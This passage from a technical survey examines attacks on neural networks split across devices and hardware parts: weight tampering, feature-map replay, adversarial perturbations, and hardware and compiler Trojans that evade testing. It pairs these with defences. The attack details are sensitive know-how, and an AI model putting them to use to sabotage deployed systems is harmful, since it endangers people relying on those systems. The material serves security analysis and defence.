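The evidence from wireless traffic comes from federated learning, where devices train a shared model by exchanging weight updates through a server. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded the sizes and timing of encrypted Wi-Fi packets for about five minutes at a time. They could tell CNNs from recurrent networks, which process sequences, with an F1 score above 98% (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). The score was up to 91% when the traffic could also come from other kinds of model. *FLINT* (2026) infers architecture from the radio-level metadata of 5G. These results support the general idea that traffic can reveal architecture more than they support any particular attack on a chain, because telling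 two families apart is much easier than identifying individual layers, and a weight update is a different message from a feature map.

Attackers who share a chip with the network can get finer detail. *NeuroPlug* (2024) summarises several attacks that work out a CNN's layers from its memory traffic and timing. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) found that variations in memory traffic reveal layer dimensions even when data and addresses are encrypted. Keeping the traffic constant made the attack nearly useless. For AlexNet, only 3% of the layer boundaries it reported were real. The equivalent in the LeNet chain would be to send messages at fixed intervals and pad each one to 864 bytes, which would roughly double the traffic.

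### When a split protects the owner of the model

A split protects a model best when the owner designed the network and trained it from scratch, so that no public copy can replace the missing layers. Each untrusted party should hold few weights, have no contact with the others, and be unable to query the finished system. The last condition is hard to meet because a supplier with no access to the running chain can still buy the product once it is on sale and query it.

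A company that contracts out only conv2 of a custom network comes close to meeting these conditions, but someone who runs a fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on neighbours' devices, and lets those neighbours use it, meets almost none of them. Any user who can make enough queries can train an imitation from the answers alone, and splitting the network doesn't prevent that. A good imitation can serve as a copy of the product, and a malicious device can also test tampered outputs on it.

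If the training data are sensitive, as patients' scans are, the trusted device should run the last layers. Zhang and colleagues also tested membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular picture was in the training set. Against a fully hidden network, the attack did no better than random guessing. To get close to that result, an enclave had to do about 17% of the computation on average if it hid the last layers, but 68% if it hid the first layers.

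## What a malicious device can alter while the network runs

A malicious device can ruin the network's answers while knowing very little about the other layers. Forcing a particular wrong answer takes slightly more information, and doing so with a change small enough to escape notice takes much more.

### Changing the weights of one layer

Mohammed and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind in 2020. They spread LeNet and AlexNet, an older CNN with five convolution layers and three fully connected ones, over Raspberry Pi computers joined by network cables. One device then changed the weights of its own layer, processed the incoming feature map as usual and passed on the result. They tried five kinds of change:

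- multiplying every weight by the same number (0.6, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.4)
- multiplying each weight by its own random number, mostly between 0 and 1
- flipping the sign of every weight
- swapping the largest and smallest weights
- replacing all the weights with random ones that have the same mean and standard deviation

The table gives LeNet's accuracy in per cent after each change.

| Layer changed | All × 0.6 | Random multipliers | Largest and smallest swapped | Signs flipped | Weights replaced |
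| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 97.9 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| conv2 | 99.6 | 97.3 | 68.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| conv3 | 100 | 97.3 | 50.3 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 1st fully connected | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2nd fully connected | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 0 | 11.6 |

Scaling has little effect because most of the network's operations preserve it. If every sum in a layer is multiplied by 0.6, ReLU still sets the negative sums to zero and keeps the positive ones, and max pooling still selects values from the same positions. The later sums shrink in proportion, so the ten scores keep their order and the answer stays the same.

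Scaling a layer's weights can still change the predicted class, because it doesn't scale the constants that each layer adds to its sums. Suppose class A has a weighted sum of 4 and a constant of 1, and class B has a sum of 6 and a constant of −0.5. B wins by 5.5 to 5. If the device multiplies only the weights by 0.6, A wins by 3.4 to 3.1. After a change to conv1, every later layer adds its own unscaled constants, which probably explains why scaling did the most damage there. In AlexNet, scaling conv1 by 0.6 left 84.8%.

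Flipping the signs in the last layer turns the highest score into the lowest, apart from the effect of the constants. The correct digit usually had the highest score, so accuracy falls to 0%, compared with about 10% for guessing. In conv1, a flipped filter responds to the opposite side of a pen stroke, so some of the digit's shape survives.

The swap changes one pair of weights per channel in a convolution layer but only one pair in a whole fully connected layer, so it barely affects the last two layers.

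Replacing the weights erases what the layer learned in training, and accuracy falls to roughly the level of guessing. The mean and standard deviation of the weights still look normal, so a monitor that checks only those two statistics would miss the change. Comparing each weight with its original value would reveal it.

#### How far to trust the percentages

Mohammed and colleagues don't report the networks' accuracy without tampering. Their LeNet scored exactly 100% after tampering, which suggests that they tested only pictures it had already classified correctly, or that the test set was small.

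The AlexNet figures are harder to interpret because the experiment probably used a small set of classes. With replaced weights, AlexNet still scored between 9% and 16%, which looks more like guessing among ten classes. The paper names ImageNet as the dataset, and guessing among its usual 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Some of the milder changes also left AlexNet near 100%, though it normally gets fewer than two in three ImageNet pictures right. The ranking of the attacks is more informative than the exact percentages, and it's similar for both networks.

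The table covers every layer, but the threat model trusts the first and last devices, so an attacker could not reach conv1 or the last layer.

#### Switching the attack on and off

On a Raspberry Pi, scaling conv3's weights took about a second, and flipping the signs in AlexNet's largest layer took more than 18 minutes. A delay like that would reveal the attack. Mohammed and colleagues therefore keep the altered weights in a spare block of memory and switch to them when triggered, so the device can behave normally most of the time, including during tests.

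A malicious owner could also leave the weights alone and alter the results computed with them. Flipping the signs of conv3's 120 sums has the same effect as flipping those of all 30,720 weights, and is much quicker. More generally, the owner can compute the correct feature map and then send a different one.

### Disturbing the feature map

In *StAIn*, Adeyemo and colleagues (2023) tested an attacker who disturbs only one device's feature maps and can't see the rest of the network. Their attack, adapted from standard gradient attacks, substantially lowered the accuracy of several CNNs, including VGG16. They also proposed filters to remove the disturbance.

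A true gradient attack on a feature map v uses the rule

v′ = v + ε·sign(∂L/∂v)

where L measures how wrong the network's final answer is and ε sets the size of the change. The gradient ∂L/∂v shows, for each number in the map, whether raising it would make the answer more wrong. The attacker has to calculate this backwards through all the later layers, and also needs a label to measure the error against. The device in *StAIn* has neither the later layers nor the labels, so it makes up labels and calculates a gradient from its own part alone.

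If device 2 treats its 256 outputs as class scores and picks one as the correct class, the usual loss rises when that output falls or any other output rises. The rule therefore subtracts ε from that output and adds ε to the other 255, whatever the picture shows. Because this pattern contains no information about which changes matter to conv3, it is closer to structured noise than to a gradient attack.

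Knowing the later layers can make a large difference. If a later score is a weighted sum of the 256 numbers and every weight is either 1 or −1, an attacker who knows the weights can shift the score by 256ε by changing each number by ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 16ε. Adding ε to every number may shift it by more or less than that, depending on whether the positive and negative weights balance. An attacker without the later layers can compensate by increasing ε, but larger changes are easier to notice.

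Random noise can have little effect on accuracy. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy added bursts of interference to the feature maps at layer 20 of VGG19. With about 10% of the values corrupted in 30% of the pictures, overall accuracy fell by 0.57 percentage points. In the harshest test, with stronger noise on 15% of the values in half of the pictures, it fell by 8.29 points. If all of that loss came from the noisy half, accuracy on those pictures fell by about 17 points. A gradient-based attack that does no better than random noise of the same size has gained nothing from using the gradient.

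#### Sending a plausible map of something else

An attacker can work without a gradient by sending a feature map that looks like a real one from a different picture. Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025) tested this in *AdVAR-DNN* on networks trained on CIFAR-100. Their attacker intercepts the map between two trusted devices, but a malicious device could replace its own output in the same way.

The attacker first records many feature maps and uses them to train a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of small networks, one of which compresses a map into a short list of numbers, typically 32, while the other expands the list back into a map. To attack, it compresses the current map to z₀, takes the list zₜ of another recorded map and mixes the two:

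z = (1 − α)·z₀ + α·zₜ

The device then expands z and sends the result to the server. At α = 0 the server should receive a copy of the original map, and at α = 1 it receives a copy of the other map. The attacker doesn't need any weights or need to know the cut point.

| Network and cut point | Normal accuracy | Copy of the original map (α = 0) | Copy of another map (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
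| AlexNet, layer 3 | 78.0% | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | 78.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG19, layer 12 | 82.2% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| VGG19, layer 16 | 82.2% | 50.1% | 42.5% |
| VGG19, layer 20 | 82.2% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| MobileNet, layer 20 | 69.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| MobileNet, layer 63 | 69.4% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The middle column shows that much of the damage comes from bad copying. MobileNet's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 2% at layer 20 before the attacker mixed in anything from another picture. VGG19 at layer 20 is a much better demonstration of the attack, because its copies still gave 78% accuracy and the attack then reduced that to zero. Yousefi and colleagues don't explain the odd result at layer 16.

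With the attack at full strength at layer 20, VGG19 was about 99% confident in its wrong answers because the later layers were correctly classifying a map of something else. An alarm for uncertain answers would therefore not have gone off. The attack needed only a modest number of recorded maps, and using more than about 2,000 did little to raise the confidence of the wrong answers.

### Forcing a particular answer

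Most of these experiments count any wrong answer as a successful attack. An attacker may instead want a specific wrong answer, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign or a corridor with an intruder classified as empty.

If the size of the change to the feature map doesn't matter, the owner of a middle device in a layer-wise chain can force a chosen answer without a gradient or any knowledge of the later layers. The owner submits a picture of a 7, checks that the service answers "7", and saves the feature map that the device sent on. A trained CNN is normally deterministic, so sending that map again produces another 7, whatever is in front of the camera. With a fixed security camera, the owner doesn't need a user account and can resend a map saved at a time when they know the corridor was empty.

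This trick doesn't transfer directly to other splits. If the devices split a layer by filters, a malicious device can replay only its own channels, and the other channels are still computed from the real picture. It could try to outweigh them by sending very large numbers, unless the number format or a range check limits the size of those numbers. If the devices split a layer by input channel, a malicious device can add any values to every output, because the system adds up the devices' partial sums. In a tile split, it can invent the contents of its own tile.

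#### Small changes need knowledge of the later layers

Steering the answer with a small change is much harder. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*, studied an attacker who has only the early layers of a network and never sees its answers. The attacker looks for one faint pattern that will mislead the network when added to any picture.

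The attacker collects 50 pictures of a target class, such as the tench, a fish, and 1,000 pictures of other things. For each of several early layers, they train a small classifier to tell the target's features from the rest. They then adjust the pattern until the classifiers mistake other pictures for the target. The 2024 version of *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* limited the pattern to changing each pixel by at most 10 out of 255 brightness levels.

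With only the first quarter of the network's main layers, the attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet from more than 70% to 33.1% for ResNet-50 and 12.3% for MobileNetV2. So an attacker with a small part of the network and no answers can do serious damage with a faint change. But patterns made from shallow layers didn't push pictures into the target class. The share classified as the target rose only when the attacker had the last of the main layers, and rose further with access to the final scores.

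The wrong answers, though, tended to fall into a few other classes. An attacker who could also see the answers might find by trial and error a pattern that produces a useful wrong class, but Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues leave that for future work.

An attacker can also train a substitute for the layers they lack. In *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning* (Rossolini, Brau and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has none of the network's weights but can collect pictures, the feature maps they produce and the final answers. The attacker trains a substitute network to match the maps and the answers, uses it to work out small changes to pictures, and tries the changed pictures on the real network. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG16-based substitute and a ResNet-56 target, 96% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 61% without the feature maps.

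The experiment shows how useful a middle device's feature maps are when the device's owner also has a user account. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the results don't show that a substitute can force a particular one.

Research on vertical federated learning comes closer to small targeted attacks on features. There, several parties hold different data about the same cases, and each sends features to a central model they trained together. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes a party that behaves honestly during training and only afterwards sends malicious features to make the central model give a chosen label. This party doesn't have the central model's weights, but it infers labels for the data before attacking. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) finds that these attacks differ mainly in the prior knowledge they assume, which attackers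 use to get labels. It argues that a realistic attack shouldn't assume any knowledge of the task. A device that joins a chain after training can't learn from the training process, so it would have to get its labels another way.

### Acting only on chosen pictures

A malicious device may escape notice if it corrupts only one output in a thousand, especially if it targets the images that matter, whereas a device that corrupts every output will soon be noticed.

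The owner of a running device can choose when to tamper, for instance by replaying an empty corridor only on the night of a burglary. To tamper only with certain pictures, the owner must recognise them from the incoming feature maps. Earlier experiments on shallow cuts showed that device 2 can often reconstruct the digit, and its owner can also train a small classifier on labelled maps. The attack by Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues used 50 target pictures, which suggests that a few labels might be enough, although it used them to steer the features rather than to recognise pictures.

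When Yousefi and colleagues grouped recorded feature maps without using labels, the maps separated clearly by network and layer, with scores of 0.76 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups. Separation by class scored only about 0.25. An attacker without labels could therefore tell what kind of network was running but would struggle to find all the maps of a particular class, such as trucks.

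An outside supplier has to choose the attack's trigger before delivery. For this case, Odetola and colleagues propose circuits that activate when rare values appear in a feature map. This keeps the attack rare but doesn't target a particular kind of picture.

### Early and late layers

Studies seem to disagree about which part of a network is most fragile. Mohammed and colleagues found that flipping all the signs in a layer did the most harm late in the network. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reported that flipping only a few signs did more damage in the first layers. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (2023) also concluded that deeper feature maps are more robust, but Yousefi and Debroy's attack produced more confident errors when the network was cut at a deep layer.

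These findings are compatible because the studies changed different things.

| Source | What the attacker changes | Where it does most | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohammed and colleagues | The sign of every weight in a layer | Late | The change reverses the scores almost directly |
| *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* | The signs of a few weights | Early | Errors in basic features spread through all later layers |
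| *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* | The numbers in a feature map | Early | Early maps usually have more numbers to change |
| Yousefi and colleagues | The whole map, for a generated one | Late, for confident errors | A generator can copy deep maps more convincingly |

LeNet shows why altering a few weights has more effect near the start of the network. Each weight in conv1 is used at 24×24 = 576 positions, each weight in conv2 at 64, and each weight in conv3 at one. Conv1 also has only 150 weights, so flipping one changes 0.67% of the layer's weights, compared with 0.003% in conv3.

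The result about a few weights matters most when an attacker can corrupt only a little of a device's memory. The owner of a malicious device can change all of its memory or replace its output, so no middle position in a layer-wise chain is safe. A device's position mainly affects how small or convincing the change can be.

A network can also look more fragile because the attacker knows more of it. The faint patterns made by Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues generally worked better on ResNet-50 when the attacker had more layers, because the attacker could aim them better. On MobileNetV2, having the first quarter of the network was almost as useful to the attacker as having all of it.

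### Testing each part in turn

The owner of a split network can run the parts on trusted machines and tamper with them one at a time to find out how much each can alter.

1. **Measure the normal accuracy.** Use pictures like those the system will see, and save the answer to each one. With 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of about 90%, chance alone can move the result by about 2 percentage points either way, so smaller drops mean little.
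2. **Try crude changes.** For each part, flip the signs, replace the weights with random ones and add noise to the output. Repeat the random changes several times, because one draw may be much more harmful than another.
3. **Measure the size of every change.** A simple measure is ‖v′ − v‖ / ‖v‖, the length of the difference between the two maps divided by the length of the original. Increase the change in steps and record final accuracy at each one. For every part, note the smallest change that causes an unacceptable drop.
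4. **Replay real maps.** Replace the part's output with its output for a different picture, and check how often the network gives the other picture's answer. This should be every time for a whole layer in a chain, but it may be much less often for a few channels.
5. **Run a true gradient attack.** The owner has the whole network and the correct labels, and can therefore calculate the gradient that an outsider can't. Then repeat the attack with only what the threat model gives the device. The gap shows how much the protection depends on keeping the later layers and the answers secret.
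6. **Look at the wrong answers.** Record the accuracy for each class and which classes the errors fall into. A drop of one percentage point could be harmless, or it could mean that the network misses every stop sign.
7. **Tamper with parts together** if they have the same owner or supplier.

In a layer-wise chain, any middle device can replay an old feature map, so layer-by-layer results are less useful for showing which devices an untrusted party may safely run than Mohammed and colleagues suggest. They are more useful for deciding which changes a check must detect. If a 5% change to device 2's output is enough to ruin the network's answers, a check that detects only changes above 20% won't protect the system.

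## What a supplier can build into its part

An outside supplier has to build any harmful logic and its trigger into the circuit before delivery. Suppose the owner of the LeNet chain sends conv2 to one firm and conv3 to another, and keeps the other layers in-house. Each firm returns a bitstream, which is very hard to read, and the owner has to decide whether to load it.

### Trojans that need the whole network

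*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) describes an attack by a chip manufacturer that knows a network's architecture and all its weights but has none of its training or test data. The manufacturer picks a trigger picture and calculates which values in a hidden layer must change to make the network give a wrong answer for that picture. It then adds circuits that make those changes only when the layer receives the values that the trigger picture produces.

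In a seven-layer digit classifier, changing about two of the 5,880 values in the fifth layer could cause a wrong answer, and forcing a chosen answer took about 23 changes. (The abstract gives the smaller figure for a chosen answer, which contradicts the results table.) The network's answers to ordinary test pictures stayed the same. A supplier that has only conv2 couldn't build this Trojan, because the calculation works backwards from the answer through all the later layers.

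*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides a Trojan between the weights and the circuit. The manufacturer adjusts the weights so that up to three of the values the network computes become unusually large when a picture contains a certain mark, such as a small red square. One added circuit detects those large values, and another raises the final score of the attacker's chosen class. In software, without the added circuits, the altered network still classifies marked pictures correctly, so tests of the model don't reveal the Trojan.

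The simplest version of the Trojan changed the network's answer for every marked picture in four datasets when run on the tampered hardware, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. The extra circuits took up at most about 0.1% of the chip. Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan undetectable because it is so small, but they ran no hardware detection tests.

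HAMLOCK changes the final scores, so keeping the last layer in-house blocks this form of the attack. Splitting a network therefore stops some Trojans, but not FeSHI, which a supplier can build into a single part.

### A Trojan inside one part

FeSHI relies on test data, which the supplier runs through its own layers. The supplier records each layer's outputs to find which values are common and which are rare, then chooses a rare range as the trigger. When a value in that range appears, the circuit sets much of the feature map to zero before passing it on.

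A small sample of images is enough to estimate the range of a layer's outputs and the thresholds that mark off extreme values. Odetola and colleagues found that the output range of one late layer differed by only 2.73% between 50 images and 100. For conv1, they compared groups of 100 to 500 digits with a set of 1,000, and the thresholds moved by at most 4.5%.

They also measured how many values the circuit has to set to zero to damage LeNet's accuracy.

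| Accuracy lost | Values set to zero in conv1 | Values set to zero in conv2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,008 of 3,456 (29%) | 384 of 1,024 (38%) |
| 50% | 2,304 (67%) | 640 (63%) |
| 90% | 3,168 (92%) | 896 (88%) |

Only the conv2 column describes something an outside supplier could do, because the threat model keeps conv1 in-house. The supplier couldn't produce these figures itself, since measuring accuracy takes the whole network, but it can simply set nearly everything to zero. In conv1, going from 29% to 92% added only 257 lookup tables (the small memories that implement an FPGA's logic) to about 40,000. The supplier lacks the fine control it would need to cause subtle errors or a particular wrong answer.

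*SoWaF* describes an earlier attack with a similar trigger, which monitors a single position in the feature map. Its payload applies a layer's filters in the wrong order. The weights keep their values, so comparing them with the originals doesn't reveal the attack. In a small trial, reordering the filters changed 72% of the output values by more than 95%.

### How well hidden these Trojans are

Odetola and colleagues ran five sets of 200 digits through a LeNet with the Trojan in conv1. The trigger fired 10 to 20 times per set when it monitored every value in the layer, 4 to 15 times when it monitored one channel, and 0 to 5 times when it monitored one position. The SoWaF trigger fired 5 to 9 times per set.

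They describe this as random and hard to detect, but most of these rates are high enough to show up in ordinary testing. The owner has the network in software and can calculate the correct feature map for any input, so ten maps out of 200 with most of their values missing would stand out. The final answers would also be less accurate. If a LeNet is normally 99% accurate and there is a 90% chance of spoiling a correct answer each time the trigger fires, accuracy falls to between 90% and 95%. An owner might still blame a smaller drop on the hardware's less precise arithmetic, and the single-position trigger may not fire at all in a set of 200 inputs.

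FeSHI's design procedure also accepts a trigger that fires up to 25 times on the supplier's test data. Such a part would fail if the owner reran that data. A more careful supplier would choose a range that never occurs in the test data, but then it couldn't know whether the Trojan would ever fire in use.

The theory behind the attack is weaker than the experiments. Odetola and colleagues argue that a layer's outputs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, because its inputs and weights do. They cite Cramér's theorem, which works in the other direction. If the sum of two independent random quantities is normal, each of them must be normal too. The theorem also doesn't cover products, and a convolution multiplies inputs by weights. Trained weights are fixed numbers, and the mostly black pixels of a handwritten digit don't follow a bell curve. This hardly weakens the attack, since the supplier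 can count rare values in the test data without a formula.

The normal distribution helps explain why the whole-layer trigger fires so often. About 0.27% of normally distributed values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is nearly three values per picture in a map of 1,024 numbers. A value can be rare at each position and still turn up somewhere in most pictures, so the supplier has to choose a much narrower range or watch fewer positions.

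#### The extra hardware

FeSHI's abstract reports that the Trojan uses up to 2% more lookup tables and less than 1% more resources overall. But in the detailed results for LeNet, the Trojan used 5% to 6.83% more lookup tables, and it increased processing time by up to 7.15% in conv1 and up to 2.21% in conv2. These percentages compare the Trojan with a circuit for the whole of LeNet, so the same Trojan would be a larger share of a circuit that contained only conv2.

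The abstract of *SoWaF* reports a logic increase of less than 2.36% and, without giving figures, higher memory use in two of the five versions. For LeNet, the conv2 version needed 26% more memory blocks and the conv3 version needed 285% more. For the CIFAR-10 network, one version used 3.2% more flip-flops, which store single bits.

Some of the absolute figures are doubtful too. Both papers name the Zynq 7020 as their chip, which has about 53,200 lookup tables. SoWaF reports that its clean LeNet uses 118,500, and FeSHI reports 56,321 for its clean CIFAR-10 network. Neither network would fit on the chip, so these numbers are probably estimates from the design software.

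### A tampered compiler

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked the design software instead of a part. FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit. The attacker, perhaps a rogue employee, alters the compiler so that it adds a Trojan while generating the circuit's code. The attacker needs no access to the training data or the trained network, and the network stays unchanged.

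The Trojan counts pictures and changes the scores in the final layer, either on every Nth picture or on every picture from the Nth onwards. FINN can check a circuit by comparing its output with the model's, but it uses a single input and resets the circuit for each check, so the count never gets high enough to trigger the Trojan.

The table gives the accuracy with N set to 5.

| Version | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
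| --- | --- | --- |
| No Trojan | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Answer forced to class 3, every fifth picture | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Answer forced to class 3, from the fifth picture on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Two scores swapped, every fifth picture | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Two scores swapped, from the fifth picture on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Score of class 3 lowered, every fifth picture | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Score of class 3 lowered, from the fifth picture on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

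The circuits slowed down by at most 3.5%. They used up to 6.71% more lookup tables for the digit network and up to 2.50% more for the larger CIFAR-10 network. When N is 5, any test of a few dozen consecutive pictures would expose the most damaging versions, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a larger N.

FINN-Tro doesn't depend on a split, and each network ran whole on one board. If a network were split across a chain of devices, the counter would work in any part, but the payload needs the final scores, which the owner computes in-house. Computing them in-house doesn't help if the owner also uses the tampered compiler, because the part that everyone trusts then contains the Trojan. Independent suppliers who use that compiler could also deliver parts with the same Trojan.

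| Attack | What the attacker needs | What sets it off | Could the supplier of one middle part use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clements and Lao | Architecture and all weights | A chosen picture | No, the calculation needs the later layers |
| Amgain and colleagues, HAMLOCK | Architecture, all weights, the output circuit | A mark in the picture | No, it changes the final scores |
| Odetola and colleagues, FeSHI | Its own layers and test data | A rare value in a feature map | Yes |
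| *SoWaF* | Its own layers and test data | A rare value at one position | Yes |
| Ahmed and colleagues, FINN-Tro | Control of the compiler | A number of pictures | The counter, but not this payload |

### Inspecting the design

An owner who receives only a bitstream can do little more than test it from outside. *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), the US National Security Agency's guidance for military FPGA projects, requires outside designs to arrive as readable source code even at the lowest level of assurance, and the project then examines the code for malicious functions. The agency's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* list, with entries up to August 2026, shows no newer edition. FeSHI's arrangement wouldn't meet the source code requirement. With the source code, the owner can also build the bitstream on their own machines instead of using the supplier's.

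Automated scanning can help with the review. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise Trojans in circuit descriptions. It found 92.3% of the Trojans in their own dataset. A FeSHI trigger may be especially hard to spot because it compares a number with a threshold, as activation functions and pooling also do.

The owner also needs to know that the bitstream matches the source. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2021) addresses this by comparing the original circuit description with the low-level circuit that the vendor's closed tools produce. The NSA recommends such a comparison, or a reproducible build, if the design software has no valid signed checksum. In a reproducible build, a third party obtains the same software independently and compiles the same source with the same settings. The resulting bitstream should match the original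 except for details such as timestamps.

Neither method catches everything. If someone tampered with the software before the vendor released it, both copies contain the same fault and the files still match. FINN-Tro inserts its Trojan into the code that FINN generates, so if an owner starts the comparison from that code, both files will contain the Trojan and match. Detecting it requires starting the comparison from the trained network, with a second copy of FINN from a separate source.

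If the supplier won't release the source, the owner can at least screen the bitstream. Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues built a system that does this (*Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, 2026). It looks for abnormal bitstreams just before a small FPGA board loads them, without source code or the vendor's tools. A screen like this can raise suspicion about a part, but it can't prove that the part computes only conv2.

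#### Comparing resources and timing

The owner can notice an extra 5% of lookup tables only by knowing how many a clean design would use. Clements and Lao make the same point about chips, where most detection methods need a trusted "golden circuit" and normal manufacturing variations can hide a small Trojan. A bitstream has no manufacturing variations, but clean designs of the same network can differ. The clean LeNet circuits in SoWaF and FeSHI differ by 14% in processing time, twice the largest delay that a FeSHI Trojan caused.

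The comparison is therefore useful mainly when the owner can compile trusted source with the same tools and settings. If the supplier sends only a bitstream, the owner may have to rely on the supplier's own report of resource use, which can be false. Timing is easier to measure independently, but it is a weaker sign of tampering. A FeSHI trigger that monitored one position after pool1 added two clock cycles to a total of nearly 600,000, and several tampered circuits were slightly faster than the clean one.

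### Choosing what the supplier sees

The owner can create test data for the supplier by running random arrays, rather than real pictures, through the software version of conv2. This works because a correct circuit has to give the right output for any input. Odetola and colleagues suggest this as a defence against their own attack, because random data gives the supplier a false idea of which values are rare.

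Suppose conv2's real outputs rarely exceed 400, but the random inputs often push them to 1,000. The supplier might choose a trigger value above 1,000, which no real picture would reach. If the random outputs all stayed below 100, the supplier might choose 150, and the Trojan would fire so often in use that the owner would soon notice.

Nobody has tested this defence in an experiment. The supplier still has the layer's weights, and the number format that the owner specifies shows roughly how large the values can get. If the network is public, or closely related to a public one, the supplier can run ordinary pictures through the public network to find the values' actual ranges. A counter doesn't depend on the values.

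### Testing the finished part

FINN-Tro and HAMLOCK leave no sign of misbehaviour in the software model, so the owner has to test the finished hardware. The test images should be real ones that the supplier has never seen, because a supplier that knows them can make sure the Trojan doesn't activate on them.

The owner should compare the part's whole output with the software version's, not only the network's answers. Setting 38% of conv2's values to zero reduced LeNet's accuracy by just 10%, so checking only the answers would miss roughly nine out of ten Trojan activations. *FM-ModComp* (Odetola, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2023) also proposes comparing hardware with software as a defence. The software should use the same number format as the circuit. Otherwise the owner has to allow for small differences, which can mask a Trojan's changes.

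A longer test can find rarer triggers. For a 95% chance of seeing the Trojan activate at least once, the owner needs about 60 pictures if it activates on 5% of them, 300 if it activates on 1%, 3,000 if it activates on 0.1%, and three million if it activates on one in a million.

Odetola and colleagues suggest testing with inputs that produce extreme values, which can shorten the search because a FeSHI trigger is likely to be among those values. The owner has the weights and can use them to work out inputs that move each output across its whole scale. Testing 1,000 evenly spaced levels will reach any trigger range wider than a thousandth of the scale. If the part contains several layers, the owner has to do this for the hidden layers too.

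To evade this test, Odetola and colleagues designed a version of the Trojan that switches between five trigger ranges, depending on the input. If each range is equally likely, a test value in one of them sets off the Trojan only one time in five, but the chance that 14 varied attempts all miss is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. A trigger that needs particular values at two positions at once is much harder to find. If each value occurs in one picture in 1,000, independently of the other, the pair occurs in one in a million.

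Finding a Trojan that is triggered by a counter takes a long test run without a reset, and even then the Trojan may trigger on the next picture. The owner can limit this risk by reloading the bitstream regularly. If a part has processed 100,000 pictures correctly without a reset, reloading it at least once every 100,000 pictures in use stops a simple counter from getting further than it did in the test. This fails if the Trojan can store its count in memory that survives the reload.

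Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's inventors, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would combine checks on the finished chip with monitoring during operation. (Checking answers while the system runs is a separate problem.)

### Dividing the work among suppliers

Giving conv2 and conv3 to unrelated firms makes the model harder to copy. But the FeSHI attack can be carried out from a single part, so each additional supplier is another that could sabotage the system.

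Two suppliers that do collude could put the trigger in one part and the payload in the other. Conv2 might mark certain feature maps with a change small enough to pass for a rounding error, and conv3 might misbehave only when it receives that mark. Each part could then pass its own test. The owner should also test the assembled chain, with conv2's actual output going into conv3, although this finds the Trojan only if a test picture triggers it.

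*A Touch of Evil* (2017) builds secure cryptographic hardware from components that nobody fully trusts, which can share a secret key and use it jointly. In the split network, however, conv2 and conv3 do different jobs, so an honest conv3 can't make up for a malicious conv2. The owner could order conv2 from two firms and compare the results, but for acceptance testing the software version already provides the correct output. A second circuit is more useful once the system is running, when recomputing every feature map in software would defeat the purpose of the split.

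## Links, coordination and availability

Even if every supplier delivered a clean circuit and every device owner is honest, the split creates vulnerabilities that a single board doesn't have. In the LeNet chain, the 864 numbers that pool1 outputs cross a network to another device instead of staying on one board. A coordinator chose that device, and someone has to keep its firmware secure.

| What the split adds | What an attacker can do | What suffers | Ordinary remedy |
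| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages between devices | Read them | Secrecy of the input and of the model's structure | Encryption |
| | Change them or send false ones | Correct answers | Authentication |
| | Send an old message again | Correct answers | A counter in every message |
| | Block or jam them | Availability | Resending, a cable, a second route |
| A coordinator | Decide which device runs which part | Everything | A trusted machine, signed assignments |
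| Devices that join and leave | Get a useful place in the chain, or drop out | Everything | Identity checks, attestation, spare devices |
| Firmware on every device | Install malicious software | Everything | Secure boot, signed updates |

### Protecting the messages

Authenticated encryption protects a feature map against both eavesdropping and tampering. The sender scrambles the feature map with a secret key and adds a tag, a short code that only someone with the key can compute. If anyone alters the message on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the message.

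A tag doesn't stop an attacker from recording a message and sending it again, because the recorded tag is still valid. An attacker could therefore replay the feature map of an empty corridor without being able to read it. To prevent this, the sender numbers each message and computes the tag over both the number and the content, and the receiver rejects any number it has already seen. Sen and Dasgupta recommend TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, because it does all of this. They also recommend mutual authentication, in which both devices prove their identity.

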